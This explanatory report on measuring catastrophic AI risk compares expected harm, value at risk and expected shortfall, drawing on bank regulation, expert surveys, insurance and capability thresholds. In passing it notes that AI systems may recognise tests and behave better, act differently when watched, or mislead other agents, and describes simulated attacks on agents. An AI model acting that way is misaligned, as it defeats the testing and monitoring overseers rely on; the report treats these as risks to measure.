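| Expected harm | $1.004 billion | $21.1 billion |
| VaR, 99% | $0 | $1 trillion |
| ES, 99% | $100.4 billion | $1 trillion |

Expected harm rises in proportion to the error. ES rises only tenfold, because it is capped at the largest loss on the analysts' list, while VaR jumps from zero to that same loss.

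When steps are dependent, multiplying their probabilities can misstate the overall risk even if each probability is correct. Suppose that 10% of attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of completing any step, while the rest have a 13.3% chance. The average is still 20% per step. But the chance of completing all five steps is 0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.133⁵, or about 3.3%, roughly 100 times the 0.032% given by multiplying the averages.

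The methodology paper guards against this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step, given success at all earlier steps. In this example, the correct answers are 20%, 40%, 67%, 77% and 80%, because most of the attackers who reach the later steps are skilled. A trial of the third step with typical attackers would accurately find a success rate of 20%, but the correct input to the risk model is 67%, the rate among attackers who completed the first two steps.

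The number of attempts can depend on the chance of success too, since easier attacks attract more attackers. The researchers say they have not yet modelled this link. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, they make 100 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If it helps a lot, they make 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of successes is 5.05, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives only 3.03.

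### Near misses

Failed attacks can reveal some of these errors long before a catastrophe does. The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts would get past each step, on average, if all attackers were alike and if 10% of them were skilled:

| Steps completed | All attackers alike | 10% skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 53 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 41 |
| 5 (attack succeeds) | 0.32 | 33 |

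Someone who recorded only the first step could not tell the two cases apart. By the second step, there would be twice as many near misses as if the attackers were all alike, and by the third, almost seven times as many. An analyst could notice the problem even if a final safeguard stopped every attack.

Elicitation probabilities apply the same idea to a model's answers, because they measure how close a safe answer came to being harmful. Near misses in the outside world are harder to count because many failed attempts go unnoticed. According to the methodology paper, reports of AI incidents are too scarce for solid statistics. Better monitoring would also increase the number of recorded near misses even if the risk stayed the same.

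Near misses are also least informative about the last steps, which determine how bad the harm is. If a laboratory stopped a hundred suspicious orders for genetic material, analysts would learn something about how many people try to make a pathogen, but almost nothing about how many people one would kill.

### Calibrating experts

Where data are lacking, analysts can still test the experts who supply the estimates. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Analysts ask each expert questions from the expert's own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

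With 20 questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1 on average. Suppose an overconfident expert gets 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half of the true values fall outside ranges that should contain 90% of them. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, and here it is about 0.0001. Cooke's method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be calibrated by giving very wide ones. The product is the expert's weight in the final estimate. The method can also exclude experts whose calibration score is too low.

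*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes calibration exercises for its experts but weights every expert equally. Cooke's weights would probably improve estimates of quantities like the number of ransomware attacks, where good test questions exist. For catastrophes, the test questions have to be about something else, and an expert who estimates last year's fraud losses well may be bad at estimating deaths from a new pathogen.

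Calibration in the middle of a distribution does not show that an expert is calibrated in the tail either. The true value should exceed an expert's 99.9th percentile in only about one of every 1,000 questions. It would take about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing this even once, so no realistic test could distinguish a good 99.9th percentile from one that should have been ten times higher.

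### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports the largest recent set of expert estimates. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

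The experts considered 24 types of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that current practices continue and once on the assumption that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

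| Risk | Current practices | 95% interval | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Under current practices, the panel's average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The intervals show the uncertainty in that average, and individual answers varied more widely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the tails, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals.

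There are reasons to suspect that these very high probabilities are too high. People who are worried about AI may be more likely to answer the survey, and the researchers cite evidence that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. The study did not weight experts by their performance on questions with known answers. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

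Even if the probabilities were exactly right, they would not be enough to calculate ES. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm, so the worst 1% of outcomes lies entirely within the top level. That level has no upper limit, and the experts did not say how the probability was spread within it. A loss of $101 billion and the death of most of humanity count the same. The level below catastrophic ends at $10 billion in losses, so a loss of $50 billion fits in neither level.

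The five-year period ends in September 2030, and someone could then compare the forecasts with what happened. How much this would reveal depends on how the risks are related, which the survey did not cover. If the 24 risks were independent and current practices continued, the panel's averages would imply at most a 7% chance that no catastrophe of any type occurs. Five years without one would then be fairly strong evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. If instead any catastrophe would also count as a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the chance would be 78.5%, and the same outcome would be very weak evidence of this.

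## Which lessons from bank regulation carry over to AI

Bank supervisors have relied for three decades on risk estimates that they could only partly check. They have seen models pass their tests and then fail, abandoned one family of models, and watched banks choose assumptions that suited them. AI regulators can learn from this, but most of the lessons depend on features of banking that may not hold for AI, such as losses that money can repair or results that arrive daily.

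### Clean records before the 2007 crisis

In 2006 the Swiss bank UBS had no exceptions to its VaR. In 2007 it had 29 and lost $19 billion on mortgage securities. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, compares five banks:

| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions expected per year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 |
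| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| UBS | 99% | 3 | 0 | 29 |

UBS's year without exceptions in 2006 was unremarkable, since a correct 99% model has an 8% chance of such a year. But the trade-press report *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* notes that the bank's exceptions in the third quarter of 2007 were its first since 1998. The chance of a correct model going eight and a half years without an exception is about one in two billion. UBS's VaR had been much too high for calm markets but was still far too low for the crisis.

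O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same pattern at five large, unnamed US banks. From the early 2000s through the crisis, four of the five had an exception rate statistically consistent with 1%, but almost all the exceptions came after June 2007. Before then, the banks' average VaR was roughly twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days, partly because their daily results included fees and interest that VaR does not cover.

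The main problem was that the estimates adapted too slowly. Banks estimated VaR from one to five years of market history, and in 2007 much of that history was calm. Jorion describes a further mistake at UBS, which treated the top-rated slices of mortgage-backed securities like ordinary AAA corporate bonds, so its model did not capture how they would behave when house prices fell.

Expected shortfall (ES) would not have solved this problem. O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated ES from the banks' trading results, and their estimates were close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis but too low during it. A VaR model that reacted faster to changes in volatility had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and they did not cluster. Such a model needs daily results to adjust within weeks when conditions change. AI developers have such data on how their models behave but not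 on catastrophes, so a risk estimate that suits last year's AI models could stay wrong for much longer than a bank's VaR did.

Jorion recommends estimating risk from a bank's current positions instead of its past returns, and this advice does carry over to AI. His example is an imaginary fund that sells options on a stock index. It makes steady profits until the options are exercised, so the danger shows up in its positions but not in its past returns. The equivalent for AI is to test what the current model can do and check which safeguards surround it, rather than rely on years without a catastrophe under older models. Analysts could easily repeat UBS's mistake here too, by treating a new ability as a slightly better version of a familiar one.

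Exceptions can still serve as an alarm. In December 2006, Goldman Sachs noticed that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded VaR several days in a row. It investigated, cut its exposure and avoided much of the damage its rivals suffered the next summer. *Exceptions to the rule*, another trade-press article, argues that the crisis showed exceptions cannot predict which banks will fail. That is compatible with Goldman's experience, since an exception can point to a problem with a model without showing whether the bank will survive it. An AI developer could likewise treat an unexpected jump in some type of misbehaviour as a reason to investigate before anyone knows how serious it is.

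### A loss expected once in a thousand years

Operational risk is a closer comparison for AI than trading risk. It covers losses from fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and similar events. Most of these losses are small, but a few are enormous. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk, if their supervisors approved. The models had to estimate the loss that a bank would exceed in only one year out of a thousand. Banks normally needed only five years of their own loss records, which they combined with data on other banks' losses, hypothetical scenarios and judgements about their own controls.

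Five years of a bank's records have a 0.5% chance of including a one-in-1,000 year for losses. Pooling five years of records from 100 unrelated banks would raise that chance to only 39%. A bank's 99.9% figure therefore depended on the curve its analysts fitted to smaller losses.

Suppose a bank has 20 losses above $1 million in a typical year, and their sizes follow a power law. The 99.9% yearly loss is about $0.8 billion if the tail index is 1.5 and about $4 billion if it is 1.2. Five years of data would include about 100 such losses, and an index estimated from them would have a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the bank could defend either figure.

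The Basel Committee proposed withdrawing these models in 2016 and confirmed the decision in 2017. It said they were too complex, and that banks modelled operational risk so differently that nobody could compare the results. This had weakened confidence in banks' capital ratios. The Committee replaced the models with a single formula based mainly on a bank's income and its average losses over the previous ten years.

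Jorion had criticised similar yearly estimates of banks' total risk. Deutsche Bank reported that it needed €13,611 million of capital at the end of 2007 to cover losses in all but the worst one in 5,000 years. Jorion thought the figure was accurate to within several billion euros at best. The insurer AIG maintained until 2007 that it had $15 billion more capital than its model required, and then needed a $170 billion government rescue.

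The data problem is worse for AI. Banks could fit their models to thousands of smaller losses and shared loss records across the industry, yet their supervisors still abandoned the 99.9% figure. There is little reason to expect yearly tail estimates from AI developers to be more comparable. The Committee's solution, a standard formula, does not carry over easily either, because it would need a measure of size that tracks catastrophic risk from AI as well as income tracks a bank's operational losses. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't account for safeguards or access.

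### The reward for a low estimate

A bank with a lower risk estimate needs less capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter. This suggests that banks reported less risk when capital was scarce. O'Brien and Szerszen's finding that VaR was too high before the crisis complicates this account but does not contradict it, because a bank can be cautious on average and still understate its risk when it is under pressure.

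Banks can also estimate the same risk differently in good faith. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison in which large banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. For a diversified portfolio, the highest capital requirement was more than twice the lowest, although some of the difference came from supervisors' decisions rather than the models. When reasonable models differ this much, a bank can pick a favourable one without reporting a figure it knows to be false.

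Regulators responded by setting a floor for risk-weighted assets, the total on which a bank's capital requirement is based. Mehta (2026) explains in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that under the latest Basel rules, a bank that uses its own models must count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard formulas give. For AI, Mehta suggests publishing two scores for each model, one from the developer and one from a standard table, so that outsiders can see any gap.

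An AI developer has a stronger reason to report a low risk estimate than a bank does, because the estimate may decide whether it can release a product. It also bears less of the harm if the estimate is too low. Bank shareholders lose money when trading losses exceed the forecast, but as AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out, if a terrorist used an AI system to make a bioweapon, the harm would fall on society at large.

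A regulator could easily copy the shared-portfolio exercise by giving several developers and independent teams the same description of an imaginary model, including its test results and safeguards, and asking each for a loss distribution. If their estimates of expected harm differed by a factor of 100, a limit set to the nearest 10% would mean very little. The exercise would not show whose estimate was right, but it could be run this year, without waiting for a catastrophe.

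### What happens after a breach

A bank with too many exceptions faces a higher capital multiplier. It knows the rule in advance and cannot easily argue its way out, but the penalty is small, since the multiplier rises only from 1.5 to 2.

If a bank with normally distributed losses reports risk figures that are 25% too low, it will have about ten exceptions a year and be in the red zone a little over half the time. In the red zone, its capital requirement is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 times the true risk, the same as for an honest bank in the green zone. In years when it avoids the red zone, it needs less capital than the honest bank. The bigger deterrent is that supervisors can stop a bank from using its own model.

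To copy this for AI, a regulator would need to define a breach that happens often enough to matter and a penalty that can apply to a developer without regulatory capital. A catastrophe comes too late to serve as the breach. Errors in forecasts of misbehaviour are more suitable, since developers can check these forecasts within weeks. A rule could count any forecast that is wrong by more than a factor of ten as a breach, and OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking would have qualified.

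As for the penalty, Mehta suggests several controls that a regulator could tighten:

- how far a developer isolates the model from networks
- which tools the model can use
- how fast the developer can expand its use
- how often independent auditors must examine it

A more direct equivalent of the capital multiplier would multiply the risk estimate. If the limit on expected harm were $1 billion and a developer's recent forecasts had been poor, the regulator could double the developer's next estimate before comparing it with the limit. The developer would then have to bring its own estimate below $500 million, using whatever safeguards it preferred. This would work only if someone else checked the new estimate, because the developer could otherwise report a lower figure without reducing the risk.

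### What two Federal Reserve researchers think transfers

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer the fullest comparison of bank risk management with AI. Both work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. Their subject is AI agents, which take actions such as moving money, editing records or running code. They start from the formula that banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the money lost and the amount outstanding. Their version for AI is:

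expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can affect, such as the number of accounts or records. Severity is lower if someone is likely to detect the harm in time to reverse it. If an agent has a chance h of doing something harmful at each step, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With 12 steps and a 0.4% chance at each, that is 4.7%.

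They then go through the rest of a bank's toolkit. The table condenses their verdicts:

| Banking practice | Equivalent for AI agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams to build, oversee and audit models | The same division of work | Yes |
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius | Yes |
| One economic factor behind many losses | An attack that raises several risks at once | Yes |
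| Working back from failure to its causes | The same exercise, starting from a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more |
| Independent challenge of models | Red-teaming, in which testers attack the system | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Ongoing monitoring | Usage data and checks when the underlying model changes | Partly, because agents may behave differently when watched |
| Expected-loss formula | Expected-harm formula | In structure, but its factors rise together |
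| Credit for diversification | Pooling many agents | No, if they share a model |
| Capital | Controls that contain harm | No |

Nagaraj and Lee trace the failures to three differences between banks' models and AI agents. One is that a bank's credit model produces an estimate for a person or another system to use, whereas an agent acts. There may be no time to catch a mistake before the agent acts on it, so Nagaraj and Lee measure the consequences of actions instead of the error in a prediction. This difference is one of degree. A chatbot that only gives advice is closer to a credit model, because a person still has to act on the answer, and banks already run trading programs that act on their own.

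Another difference is that AI systems face attackers who look for gaps in the risk model and adapt. Banks don't face this with loan defaults, so last year's defaults help them forecast next year's. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore suggest ranking scenarios by how hard they would be for an attacker to carry out, not by how often they have happened. In their simulation, a moderate push on several weaknesses at once exceeded every limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. A stress test that makes only one factor much worse could miss this kind of attack.

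Their third difference is that AI has no equivalent of capital. A bank's losses are all in money, so a dollar of capital can cover a dollar of loss from any source, and later gains can offset it. An AI agent might leak medical records, send money to the wrong person and break a law in the same session, and there is no agreed common unit for adding up these harms. Human reviewers cannot substitute for the ability to undo an action. Some harms, such as the leak of private data, are also permanent, so no reserve can reverse them.

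This argument is right about repairing harm, but capital also makes a bank's owners more careful by giving them money to lose. A reserve could have the same effect on an AI developer even if it could never undo the damage.

### A limit that VaR meets and expected shortfall does not

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions in which an agent could take 12 consequential steps. In 3% of sessions, an attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%. The attack also made the harm harder to reverse and multiplied its reach by 2.5. A few harmful actions were irreversible payments, typically of about $80,000.

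An attack worsened every factor at once, so multiplying the factors' averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, less than half the true figure of $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

They then set a limit of $2,500 on the 99% tail of financial losses per session and added two kinds of control. One was human review, which blocked 90% of the harmful actions it examined but had limited capacity. The other made harm easier to reverse and reduced its reach. With no controls, the 99% VaR was about $17,000 and the 99% ES about $166,000. As the controls became stronger, VaR fell below $2,500, but ES levelled off above that limit.

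Even with the strongest review, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions ended in an irreversible payment of at least $50,000. These are well under 1% of sessions, so they may not affect the 99% VaR at all. But they add at least 0.00066 × $50,000 / 0.01 = $3,300 to the 99% ES, which is enough to put it over the limit.

A regulator who used VaR would have approved this system, which would make about 660 irreversible payments, worth at least $33 million, over a million sessions a year. The ES limit also allows large total losses, because it applies to each session and does not cap the number of sessions. A system that just met it could still cause $25 million a year in irreversible losses over a million sessions.

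All these numbers are invented. Nagaraj and Lee write that "no quantitative claim about a real system should be read from them", and call estimating the real values the main unsolved problem. Part of their method comes from operational risk, where banks combined a random number of losses with a heavy-tailed distribution of sizes. Nagaraj and Lee consider this a better fit for AI incidents than the models used for loans. But the same approach made banks' 99.9% estimates so sensitive to the choice of distribution that anyone using the results to set a limit would need better AI data first.

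### Whether only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee conclude from a simplified version of the model that detecting and reversing harm "cannot work" against irreversible actions, however much a company spends. They conclude that only prevention can work, for example by never giving the agent permission to make irreversible payments. Without prevention, the lowest 99% ES they could reach under the worst attack they considered was $147,979, about 59 times the limit.

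This result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers can never stop an irreversible action, but in the simulation reviewers block most of what they examine. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge among their limitations that review can partly replace prevention if it can block some of these actions.

If reviewers block a share q of irreversible actions, regardless of size, and other losses are negligible, the ES falls to (1 − q) × $147,979. To meet the $2,500 limit, they must block about 98.3% of these actions. One review that blocks 90% leaves an ES of about $14,800. Two independent reviews that each block 90% let through only 1% of the actions, which lowers the ES to about $1,480 and meets the limit. But if the second review misses 20% of the actions that got past the first, perhaps because the same disguise fools both, the ES is about $2,960, which exceeds the limit.

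Mathematically, blocking 98.3% of irreversible actions at the last moment is as good as making 98.3% of them impossible in advance. The case for prevention is that, in practice, withholding a permission from an agent keeps working when attackers improve, whereas reviewers get tired, face more cases than they can examine and may rely on the same warning signs.

Designers can also sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. If a bank holds every large payment for a day, staff have a day to cancel it. But nobody can take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or instructions that someone has already read. The conclusion seems right for those harms, even though the proof does not establish it for every system.

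### Many agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee also calculated how much money a company would need to cover the recoverable part of its agents' financial losses at the 99% level. For a single agent, the figure is $2,245. For a fleet of 256 independent agents, it falls to $153 per agent because good and bad results largely cancel out. If all 256 run on the same underlying model, it is $782 per agent, about five times the figure for independent agents.

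The claim that a shared model leaves "essentially no" benefit from diversification overstates the paper's own result. The $782 figure is about a third of what a single agent needs, so some losses still average out. More importantly, the benefit runs out, because adding agents reduces the risk from unrelated mistakes but not the risk that a single flaw or attack affects them all.

A regulator who examined each agent separately would miss this, just as separate VaR limits can miss the risk of a combined system. Using different models would help, but perhaps less than a company might hope. In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents on unrelated models can still fail together if they copy one another more in a crisis. One agent can also mislead another by sending it a persuasive message, even when there is no technical flaw.

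### Buffers made of testing and time

Mehta thinks AI regulators should adopt more ideas from bank regulation, including capital buffers. Under the proposal, which covers models that developers use internally, a riskier model would need more safety testing, more time and more independent audits before it was allowed to do more. The buffer consists of these precautions rather than money, so the proposal avoids the objection that money cannot repair irreversible harm.

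Three scores would determine its size. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level any model in the industry has attained. Another score counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. Under Mehta's placeholder weights, an hour with full access to the model counts as 1 and an hour with ordinary user access counts as 0.2. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

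Requirements would also tighten when AI capabilities advanced quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed, as some bank capital requirements do with the credit cycle. That is a sensible response to shared risk, which developers' own policies mostly leave out. But autonomy and reach would be scored relative to the industry's leading model, so if every developer doubled the autonomy of its models, their autonomy scores would stay the same even though the world would face more risk. A fixed scale would avoid this problem.

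The scores also do not estimate losses. A model with twice the compute at risk does not necessarily have twice the expected harm, so a regulator could not use the score to check a limit in dollars or deaths. Mehta accepts that the analogy with banking has limits, since there are no accounts to audit, no market that constantly reprices a developer's risk and no central bank to step in after a failure. Mehta also raises the possibility that the ratios and tiers would give false assurance, and proposes treating them as tools to calibrate in trials. That seems right until someone has shown that higher scores go with more incidents.

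A more literal version of the idea would make developers hold money in reserve, perhaps as a share of revenue that rises with the danger of their models. This would make risky models less profitable before anything went wrong. It would do much less for the victims of a large catastrophe, since a $20 billion reserve covers 2% of a trillion-dollar loss. The regulator would also have to estimate how dangerous each model is, and developers, like banks, would have reason to argue for a low estimate.

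### Insurance

Insurance would give someone other than the developer a financial interest in getting the estimate right. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes. Under the proposal, developers could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because captives would do little to restrain the parent. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

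Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell this much cover. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to monitor the others. Trout would also have the government threaten to make insurance companies offer joint cover if developers did not form a mutual. American Nuclear Insurers, which a group of insurance companies formed, is a model for this joint cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds.

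Insurers would have to price a risk with almost no history. Trout's case studies suggest they do this fairly well once they have recognised a type of disaster. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Insurers do badly with disasters they have not thought of, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout would require the AI insurer to search systematically for new threats, which would help, but no one can know how many it would miss.

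A premium would at least put a public price on the risk. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. If every claim used up the whole policy, those AI premiums would imply a 2.4% to 6% chance of a claim each year. The insurers' actual estimate could be lower, since they charge extra for risks they do not understand.

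Liability insurance also covers only the harm for which a court would hold the developer responsible. An insurer can reduce its payouts by making accidents less likely or by helping the developer avoid blame. Trout recommends strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence, to make avoiding blame less attractive. Strict liability would not help if investigators never connected an attack to the model that assisted it.

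The limit on cover is a more basic problem for tail risk. Suppose a $2 billion policy covered the model in the running example. The insurer's expected payout would be $6 million a year (0.004 × $1 billion for the smaller catastrophe plus 0.001 × $2 billion for the trillion-dollar one), while the expected harm is $1.004 billion. If the worst case were $10 trillion instead, the expected payout would still be $6 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to charge more.

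## Choosing the measure and writing it into a threshold or safety case

Insurance leaves the largest losses uncovered, so a regulator has to limit them another way. The limit could apply to expected harm, the chance of a defined catastrophe, or expected shortfall (ES). Some researchers think risk estimates are too poor for any of these and prefer thresholds based on a model's capabilities, or outright bans.

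### Expected harm

A limit meant to protect the public should be set in terms of harm to the public, and expected harm provides units that apply to many kinds of danger. Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit helps developers spend consistently on safety. Without one, a developer could accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from pathogens without noticing.

That paper lists an expected value as only one possible form of risk threshold, and notes that regulators more often set several limits, each pairing a number of deaths with a probability. It does not recommend expected harm as the measure for misuse, although Anterola and colleagues credit it with doing so. They make the fullest case for expected harm themselves.

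They divide the world's estimated $500 billion a year of cybercrime among ten types of attack. For each type, they estimate how many extra attempts a capable AI model would cause, how many of those would succeed and what each success would cost. For account theft by phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume that AI adds 20%. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year.

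The table shows their totals for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, under different kinds of access. They compare the totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
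| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

Most of the inputs are guesses, but guesses can support a verdict when the total is far from the limit. Public access would pass only if the $67.9 billion total were 68 times too high. Two methods put the success rate for break-ins at large companies at 60% and 8.4%, but using the lower rate would only reduce the total to about $52 billion. The verdict on vetted access is much less secure, because vetted access would also fail if just over three times as much misuse got past the vetting as the researchers assumed.

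Expected harm also gives a dollar lost to fraud the same weight as a dollar lost in a catastrophe. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small businesses. Attacks on critical infrastructure and other national targets contribute only about $10 million. A developer could therefore cut the total by almost three quarters without doing anything about the worst attacks. Ordinary losses are worth limiting, but tail losses need a separate limit.

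For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical estimate. There are almost no modern attacks from which to estimate how often people try, how often they succeed or how many would die. The closest substitute is a trial that compares people with and without a model's help. In Anthropic's trials, people with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the company's preset warning level of 2, but the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so these differences could be chance.

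Written protocols also leave out much of what currently stops attackers, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials and delivering the weapon. The researchers say that a biological threshold would need estimates of how much AI helps with those steps, and nobody has yet produced estimates that work across companies.

### The chance of a defined catastrophe

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of particular events. This approach suits outcomes that should almost never happen, if people can agree whether one has happened. A plane crash is easy to recognise, but it may be unclear whether an AI model caused a cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking whether the harm would have happened without the model, and possibly counting only the model's direct effects.

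British nuclear guidance sets an upper limit, above which risk is unacceptable, and a lower level, below which it is broadly acceptable. Operators between the two must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this rule vague, but it would still be useful for AI because a developer that barely met the upper limit could not stop there.

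A single limit on the chance of losing $1 billion ignores how much worse the loss could be. Some regulators deal with this by setting a lower probability for each larger death toll, which gives a frequency–severity curve. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N² per year:

| Deaths | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
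| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

The steepness of the curve determines whether it also caps expected deaths. Suppose each limit applies to accidents with at least the stated number of deaths. A plant that just met the Dutch curve at every point would have 0.0002 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill ten or more people. If the limit fell only tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, each tenfold rise would add 0.00023 expected deaths a year, and the total would keep growing up to the largest possible disaster.

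The main difficulty with using such a curve for AI appears in the last row of the table, because no safety argument is reliable enough to support a probability of one in a quadrillion. A regulator could stop the curve at the lowest probability that an argument can plausibly support, but would then need a different rule for the largest disasters.

Other industries also give little guidance on where to set the curve. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Regulators have sometimes weighed risks against benefits instead. Maritime regulators estimated benefits from company revenue, but revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

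### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) rises with the size of the worst losses, and the sum of separate ES limits caps the ES of the combined loss, which neither value at risk nor a frequency–severity curve guarantees. But when the probability of a catastrophe is smaller than the chosen tail probability, ES is a fixed multiple of expected harm, so it may seem to add nothing.

A limit on expected shortfall (ES) adds something to a limit on expected harm if the two differ in strictness. Suppose a regulator caps expected harm at $1 billion a year and 99.9% ES at $100 billion. For losses that happen in at most one year in 1,000, ES is 1,000 times expected harm, so the ES limit amounts to a $100 million limit on expected harm. The regulator is therefore ten times as strict about very rare catastrophes as about everyday losses.

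| Harm per year | Expected harm | ES, 99.9% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million of fraud every year | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Passes both |
| 10% chance of $50 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | Fails on expected harm |
| 1 in 2,000 chance of $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $500 billion | Fails on ES |

Both measures depend heavily on the largest loss that the analysts imagine. A frequency–severity curve has an advantage here, because analysts can estimate the chance of losing at least $1 billion without knowing how much larger the loss could be. Anyone who has calculated ES already has the loss distribution, so publishing the curve as well would take almost no extra work.

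### Capability thresholds and bans

Koessler and colleagues want developers to set risk thresholds now but treat them as one consideration among several until risk estimates improve. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a developer to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto a release.

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for cyber risk based on a test rather than an estimate of harm. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network using at most 100 million tokens. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. No earlier model had completed it. The researchers would keep this trigger even if their dollar figures turned out to be wrong.

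The proposed trigger applies only when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero, so that one lucky run can't set it off. But one success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of 0.25%, which is enough to set it off. Requiring a bound of at least 1% would work better, because one success in ten would fall short, while two would give a bound of 2.5%.

A lower bound also puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, so a developer claiming its model is safe should have to use the upper bound. The researchers sketch a more cautious rule for biology, which would apply if the 90th percentile of the estimated increase in attackers' chance of success exceeded a set level, such as a doubling.

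For automated AI research, they suggest a threshold of five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview represented 2.7 times the usual rate. Outsiders can check such a figure using published test scores, but like Anthropic's own threshold, it does not measure harm.

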